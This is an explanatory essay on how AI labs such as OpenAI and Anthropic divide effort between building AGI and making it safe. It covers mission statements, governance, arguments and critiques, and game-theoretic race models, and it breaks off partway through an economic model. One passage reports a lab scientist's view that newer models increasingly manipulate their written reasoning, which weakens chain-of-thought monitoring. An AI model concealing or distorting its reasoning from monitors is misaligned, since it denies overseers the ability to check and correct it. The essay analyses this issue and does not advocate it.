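# How AI labs divide their effort between building AGI and making it safe

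## What the labs say their missions are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The exact threshold is disputed, and each company that hopes to build AGI defines it a little differently. Several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also say they exist to make the technology safe. Both parts of this dual mission draw on the same computers and staff.

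All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Capability research makes models able to do more, such as writing longer programs or proving harder theorems. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or through the models' own behavior. Alignment is the branch of safety research that tries to make a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. For example, training a chatbot to tell the truth when a lie would please its user is alignment, while testing whether it would help someone grow a dangerous virus is another kind of safety research. Nearly all of this work uses compute, the processing power of AI chips. Companies usually measure it in chip-hours, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours.

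### OpenAI from its launch to the Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its stated goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would most benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The announcement does not use the term AGI. Its signatories, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote of "human-level AI" and argued that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

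One sentence of that announcement has changed since publication. On OpenAI's site, it now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which the Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, reproduces the sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending from OpenAI's website a day later. The original phrase is clumsy and the edit may have been just tidying, but it removed the text's only limit on how widely to spread the technology.

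OpenAI's fullest statement of its mission is its 2018 Charter, which it still publishes. The Charter says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is narrower than "most intellectual work" because it covers only paid work and requires the systems to work independently. OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others do so.

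OpenAI's Charter has separate headings for making AGI safe and for building it. Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting the rest of the field to adopt that research. Under "Technical leadership", it says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

Under the Charter's safety heading, OpenAI also makes a promise often called the assist clause or stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI worried that late AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If another project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two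 years". The Charter doesn't specify who would judge the other project's values or whose estimate of the odds would count.

A year later, in 2019, OpenAI dropped its founders' modest spending plans and set up a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn. It said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and talented staff. OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* offers the cap and the assist clause as evidence that the company's structure gave it the right incentives. The essay also says that the "ratio of safety progress to capability progress" should rise, a rare remark on the balance between the two aims.

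### The 2026 principles

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept OpenAI's mission sentence and set out five new headings under it: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI (2026) repeated these headings in a policy agenda that June. Safety no longer has its own heading, but it appears under two of the five. Under empowerment, it is a duty to minimize harm while giving users wide latitude. Under resilience, Altman writes that OpenAI must also make safe systems and keep working on technical alignment. He acknowledges that the company may one day have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

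The new text omits the assist clause. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as OpenAI no longer being willing to step aside for a safer rival. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects there will be periods when it has to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is looser than the assist clause because it specifies no trigger and doesn't require any lab to stop competing.

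This may reflect a change of theory. The 2018 clause makes most sense if one project will reach AGI first and the others should stop competing with it. In 2026, Altman starts from a dislike of any small group holding the technology. In a blog post quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing it widely so that no one has the ring.

Still, the Euronews headline goes too far, because OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. Since October 2025 it has had an agreement with the state of California to keep publishing the document. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company's turn to profit, counted this as an important concession. It also pointed out that the assist clause is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and would be legally binding only if it were. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI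 to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it.

### Did OpenAI drop the word "safely"?

OpenAI did remove wording from its mission statement in one document, its tax return, but the history is messier than most reports suggest. US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which asks them to describe their mission. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected every version of OpenAI's answer, noted that the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The table follows the wording in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026).

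| Tax years | Stated aim | Words about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, plus "safely" | Yes |
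| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | No |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew wide attention to the last change in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, where he took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, according to the texts reprinted in Fortune by Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, although the article wrongly says it was in every earlier filing. The looser phrase "safe AI technology" had been there all along, for instance in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)*, but it has gone too, so the 2024 mission line is the first that doesn't mention safety.

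The replacement, though, is the mission sentence of the 2018 Charter, and that sentence never contained "safely". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, still uses the older phrase about AI that "safely benefits humanity" a few lines further down, in the account of the year's accomplishments. Gioino quoted OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

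That explanation is plausible for the deletion of "safely", but it fits less well with the deletion of the language describing the mission as free of any need to make money. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still included that language. Before filing the next one, the company took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that, as Ebrahim recounts, would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business with no cap on profits.

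### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

The restructuring that followed in October 2025 turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside others, such as those of society or the environment. Ebrahim cautions that the board decides how much weight each interest gets and what to report about the results.

The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares in this company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Ebrahim describes the nonprofit as having given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which treats ownership and control as the same thing. Other shareholders do have some say over the board. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote can also remove directors, up to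 a third of the board in any twelve months.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the Group's board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Ebrahim objects that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when the mission sentence does not mention it. The agreement partly addresses this by naming safety decisions explicitly, but directors must still work out what "benefits all of humanity" requires in a given case.

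Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's new structure better than the company's first proposal but worse than the old one. The mission used to come before profit in every decision, but now it does so only in safety and security matters. The nonprofit has also lost the right to govern AGI once it exists. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

The nonprofit's own wealth now depends on the company too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Foundation's latest tax filing put its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. These holdings include a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

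### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and 14 colleagues eventually joined him, including his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy.

*Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, reproduces Amodei's remarks on why a group left OpenAI. He says its members shared two beliefs after working on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They thought that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers added more compute, and that scale was not enough, because more compute does not set a model's values. They also trusted one another and wanted to work together. This account already contains both halves of the dual mission, and it is milder than the popular version, in which safety-minded researchers walked out on a reckless employer.

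Guo and colleagues also cite reports of a sharper quarrel over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and of fears among some staff that commercial interests would capture the field. In its public notice in December 2020, OpenAI did not mention a quarrel. It said the people leaving planned a project with less product development and more research, and offered its support.

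Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with no nonprofit above it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its certificate of incorporation, which says the company's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Guo and colleagues explain that directors still have a duty to increase profits, but the law lets them put the mission first. OpenAI's directors work under a stronger rule in safety matters, where they may consider only the mission. However, Anthropic's purpose clause includes the word "responsibly", and OpenAI's mission sentence has no equivalent.

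### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's mission, also in Lévesque's collection, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This is the aim of one division of Google, a company with ordinary shareholders. Lévesque observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. None of these one-line missions includes a rule for when building faster conflicts with building more safely.

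Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, launched with a safe superintelligence as its only planned product, so in principle it has no other business to distract it. Musk started xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he testified in his lawsuit over OpenAI's mission that the builders of AGI should be free of any need to make money, then acknowledged that xAI, which SpaceX had recently bought, is a for-profit. Meta and Microsoft were large companies long before they took up AGI, and neither was founded to make it safe.

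### What the two aims compete for

A company with both aims has to divide four things between them. OpenAI's record in the year after its restructuring, as Not For Private Gain described it in September 2026, has an example of each:

- Chips: OpenAI paused some training and evaluation workloads when its model Astra neared the company's "critical" level of ability in cyber operations.
- Staff: the Foundation hired people to give out grants, but there was no public sign of anyone hired to help it oversee the company.
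- Calendar time: Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.
- Leaders' attention: the members of that committee, who can halt a release, are all part-time directors.

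## The arguments for and against doing both in one company

These conflicts would mostly disappear if companies built AGI and independent institutes worked out how to make it safe. The labs answer that the institutes would fall behind because they would lack the strongest models. The labs' critics also disagree with one another. Some think safety work inside a lab makes the danger arrive sooner, while others think it is a pretext for rules that suit big companies. A few think the labs' internal choices matter less than how well everyone else prepares.

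### Safety research needs the strongest models

The best-known case for combining the aims is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It has three premises:

1. People learn to make AI safe mainly by experimenting on AI systems. Theory alone tends to fix on problems that never arise and to miss ones that do.
2. Many of the experiments that matter only work on models at or near the frontier.
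3. Renting access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need to retrain models and study their internals.

Anthropic concludes that an organization that prioritizes safety has to build frontier models itself. It expects the worst problems to appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, also need large models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them can show it.

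The argument also depends on the claim that a careful developer at the frontier is better than a careless rival. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted a passage describing Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that powerful AI is coming regardless. The commenter was unimpressed and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology to themselves.

Anthropic admits that its safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. In 2023 it responded by being careful about what it released. It generally didn't publish capability research. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, but it prioritized safety research and began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

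The argument's strength depends on how hard safety turns out to be, which Anthropic doesn't claim to know. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, it matters little who builds the models. If safety is hard but solvable, research at the frontier could determine whether it gets solved. If it is unsolvable, Anthropic sees its job as proving this and warning the world so that development can stop. That would be awkward for a company that sells the models. It would also be hard to know when to start, because, as Anthropic warns, the worst case may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

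Andy Matuschak's published notes on Anthropic's essay call it unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He argues that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees will all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that the company should explain how they would resist. He also objects that the essay doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic publishes. This is probably the strongest reply, since it holds even if the whole scientific case is right. Good safety research may require access to frontier models, but that access may not be enough to keep a company careful.

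In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a more anxious version of the argument. Around 2017, OpenAI became convinced that progress came mainly from compute, so it gave up its modest early spending plans. It believed that scaling up was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Pachocki gives much the same reason for OpenAI's current focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

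He also thinks that concrete progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was key to the first AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, became possible only once models reasoned this way. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less as models advance, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly because they can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

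He thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defense. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to use the best of them to secure critical systems. Yet he doesn't conclude that OpenAI should go as fast as it can. He worries that no one is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and he thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

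Any lab can argue that it must stay at the frontier to have influence. If they all act on this argument, the frontier moves faster than any of them thinks wise. Economists have studied this problem in formal models of races. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's focus on self-improvement doesn't mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

If the labs are right to do both, the most useful safety results should come from people with inside access to frontier models, and rival labs should adopt those results. We would also expect a lab to slow down when its own tests go badly, since early warnings are of little use otherwise. A long list of good safety papers would support the scientific half of the case but wouldn't answer Matuschak's objection.

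### Doing both speeds up the danger

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs from within the AI safety community, thinks the labs' safety researchers are making things worse. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gives four reasons:

1. Safety researchers can't catch up, because other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
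2. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and findings about dangerous abilities can inspire other people to build them.
3. Competition changes what the companies do, and managers can order safety staff to do work they never signed up for.
4. Looking serious about safety helps a lab to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

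Ellen concludes that a technical safety researcher who joins Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good. Ellen calls the reputational benefit to the labs "safety-washing", a term often used more narrowly to mean presenting capability progress as safety progress.

RLHF is a good test case for the claim that safety work also advances capabilities. It made models better behaved and turned them into something people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledged the long-running debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and argued that it was, because the company's later alignment methods would have been impossible without it. So the two sides largely agree about what RLHF did but disagree about whether the safety gains justified the faster AI development.

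The same critic later extended the argument to Anthropic's founders, claiming that they had acted as "moderate accelerationists" while still at OpenAI. The case is openly one-sided and relies heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei planned to build GPT-3 as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that OpenAI would have time to make the model safe while the company was ahead. But OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

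Whether this did harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google invented the Transformer, the design GPT-3 used, but its executives didn't invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Not everyone thinks a delay would have been safer. Some early OpenAI staff worried that chips would pile up in the meantime and make the eventual jump in ability more abrupt. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, thinks in hindsight that this effect was real. The counterargument is that buying chips early leads manufacturers to make more of them.

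80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that lists jobs at the labs, replied under Ellen's post that it considers a job at a lab, even outside the safety teams, the best next step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if a worried person turns the job down, a less worried person will take it, and the company's shared beliefs will shift accordingly. Ellen answered that people shouldn't treat this as an individual decision, and that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would realize that it might need to start restricting the labs' work.

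The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a fuller defense when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character and principles. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He argues that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do some things, such as setting a good example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He also believes that a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall. Some people would rather restrain AI development than work on making it safe. Carlsmith supports restraint too, but he points out that many versions of it are meant to allow time for safety research, which someone has to do.

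Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. In a wiser and better-coordinated world, he concedes, no company would be free to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on the basis of what anyone knows today. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else may do it anyway. Anthropic's "calculated bet" rests on the same assumption, which the critics of GPT-3's rapid scaling dispute.

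If Ellen is right, labs should soon market their safety techniques, move safety staff gradually into product work, and weaken their promises when a rival gets ahead. Carlsmith's view predicts that a lab will sometimes give up money or time for safety and that its employees can criticize it in public. He negotiated over this freedom before joining Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. An alignment method that makes money, as RLHF did, fits both views, so it can't be used to choose between them.

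### Safety warnings protect the biggest companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was reacting to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. 404 Media quoted Clark as calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

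The argument is that regulation burdens a startup more than a company with a large legal department, and that frightened politicians regulate more. On this view, Anthropic's talk of safety protects its own position, because the company spreads fear and supports regulation. In September 2026 Sacks added that a lab that wants to slow down doesn't need Washington's permission, a challenge Bolt (2026) summed up in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

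Anthropic's first answers were mostly about its relations with the government. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had backed Trump's AI Action Plan. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei rejected the accusations and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views. These points may be true, but they don't address the complaint about startups. Fortune (2026) came closer to addressing it by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

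Anthropic's record on California's SB 1047 does not fit well with the charge that it uses the law against small rivals. The bill would have covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, about ten times what Anthropic had told investors it needed for its next frontier model, so most startups would have been exempt. Anthropic still lobbied to weaken the bill, objecting in particular to penalties before any harm had occurred, and gave it lukewarm support only after amendments. It seems to have wanted mainly a say in how strictly the law would treat it.

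That is a conflict of interest too, and it worries people who want more regulation than Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Some safety advocates suspect the labs of emphasizing risks that are cheap to address. For instance, the labs talk more about bioweapons than about compensating the writers whose work they trained on. Filtering out advice on bioweapons is fairly cheap, whereas compensating all those writers would be very expensive.

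AI labs' warnings can be true even if the labs benefit from them. Airlines with good safety records might likewise benefit from strict safety rules, but those rules would still prevent crashes. If the labs' warnings are mainly a tactic, we should expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private, and to favor rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. If the labs are sincere, we should expect them to sometimes act against their commercial interests, such as by slowing down when their rivals don't.

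There is some evidence of this. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, though two weeks is a modest sacrifice. The labs' best answer to Sacks's challenge is that a company that slows down much more than its rivals loses its place to them, which is why Pachocki wants safety standards that bind everyone.

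### Society's defenses matter more than the labs' choices

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study how AI changes society. They think both the labs and many of their critics focus on the wrong thing. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

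The "quadrant" comes from a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing capability as the main way to keep society safe. Others see the bottlenecks clearly but want to keep existing professions and rules as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. Clinical trials take years, for example, so AI may speed up drug discovery without curing diseases much sooner. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to make the trials faster.

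On safety, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and one developer's well-aligned model doesn't stop somebody from misusing another model. They conclude that society needs many kinds of defense besides alignment. They consider resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. They don't discuss how a lab should divide its chips or staff, but their view implies that even an ideal division would leave much of the work undone. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, see a similar gap in US critical infrastructure, where the adoption of AI is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

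One reply is that the institutions may fail. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to work and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, economies and states have less reason to look after them. A company that relies on AI for its labor, for instance, has reason to use its growing wealth to push governments and culture to accept the change. This can happen without any AI rebelling. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, think society can already no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, partly because destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones.

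Kapoor and colleagues can accept some of this, since they also think institutions need serious reform. It doesn't justify the labs' position either, because a perfectly aligned model could still put people out of work. The blogger oliviahelens disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues more directly in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She suspects the idea that AI is a normal technology is popular because people would like it to be true, and she considers better governance and technical progress on alignment extremely urgent.

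Resilience is also harder to separate from the labs' choices than the argument suggests. Pachocki expects the world to need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. If so, society's defenses will depend partly on how well the labs align their models and whether defenders get the strongest ones in time.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the same model should do much more damage where safeguards are weak than where they are strong, and big jumps in ability should take years to change most people's work. The fraction of a lab's compute or staff that goes to safety would then be a poor guide to how much harm AI does. Their view would look weaker if serious harm began inside the labs, where outside defenses arrive late, or if AI took over AI research, so that human researchers no longer limited its pace. They are testing for the second possibility. In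 their first trials, frontier AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

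## Economic models of the choice between speed and safety

Since 2013, researchers have studied AI races with mathematical models in which a few developers divide limited resources between speed and safety. Most of the models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium can be much more dangerous than any developer would like, even if all of them are sensible.

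### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

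A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by δ. The gain and the loss balance when

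s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five bitter rivals choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity is 0.5, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, and in a crowded race each team will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more and skimping on precautions helps a team less.

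### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. For the two bitter rivals with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if they know nothing about capabilities, but 67% if each knows only its own or if both capabilities are public. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader takes more precautions when it is far ahead and hardly any when it is only just ahead.

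Even within this model, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The information result also depends on a strong assumption, that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), lets luck affect who wins. Developers who discover they are close together still cut corners, but those who discover they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the second effect tends to be larger, and openness makes the race safer. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, each developer is tempted to leave caution to the others, and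 the risk rises.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about openness using a model of a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate. Firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them find it harder to sustain pacing, which means deliberately going slowly enough for safety to keep up. Real labs release one model after another and a small lead rarely decides the race, so these later models seem a better guide than the 2013 one. Their results support letting labs see how far their rivals have got.

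### What cheaper compute does

A lab can also buy more chips, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether cheaper compute would make the race safer. In their model a developer buys X units of compute for performance and Y units for safety:

performance = B × X^β

safety = A × Y^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as the system becomes more capable. Safety is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a safety of 3 means a 75% chance that it doesn't cause one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

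With identical developers, raising the price of compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. When compute is cheaper, developers increase both X and Y, and doubling both multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both ½, this doubling raises safety by 19% when θ is ½ but lowers it by 29% when θ is 2, even though the developer spends twice as much on safety.

There is little evidence on the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, but this is very different from measuring the odds of a disaster. They also note that θ could be negative in some markets. For instance, few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe.

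A large enough subsidy to one developer can put it so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer needs to hurry, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. A modest subsidy can raise the chance of disaster because the rivals cut corners to keep up. This can happen even when the money goes to the more safety-conscious developer, unless it is much more safety-conscious than the others. That complicates Anthropic's argument that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier. These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they are not proven to hold in general. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. A company that wanted ever more capable AI for its own sake might not slow down after its rivals gave up.

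### Racing even when AGI is a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

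The paper identifies a critical market size above which reaching AGI has negative expected value for the firm that does it, rather than positive, yet firms race anyway. A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm values a safe win at 100 and doom at −100, whoever causes it, and the chance of doom is 60%. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. If a rival wins with the same chance of doom, the firm gets nothing in the good case and loses 100 in the bad one, an average of −60. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it would rather build AGI itself than have a rival do so.

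UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that they think this helps explain why AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AGI. The model also offers another explanation for the labs' calls for regulation, which David Sacks called regulatory capture. A firm stuck in such a race gains from rules that slow every firm, including itself. The model doesn't show whether any executive reasons this way. Nor can it be used to determine whether today's market is already too crowded, because the critical size presumably depends on how much firms value winning and fear catastrophe, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

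Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, because firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Jensen and colleagues also warn that restrictions can backfire, but for a technical reason, which is how fast safety grows relative to performance.

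*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of catastrophe, however large, would not stop the race by itself, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when each player decides on its timing. Fudenberg and Koh find, on the contrary, that low risk produces perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone past the safe level, so firms can reduce it by holding back. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a lab believes that its own restraint would make the world safer, or that somebody else would just cause the same catastrophe.

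### Dividing one lab's compute three ways

Labs also need chips to serve customers, which these models leave out. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A lab divides its compute into three fractions that add up to one:

x + s + i = 1

Here x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to inference, which means running models for customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI does more and more of the research. It starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at a pace of

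φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and xK is the amount that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which grows tenfold over the period because better models are more useful for research. The exponent ε describes diminishing returns. Gan sets it to ½, so a lab needs four times the research compute to progress twice as fast.

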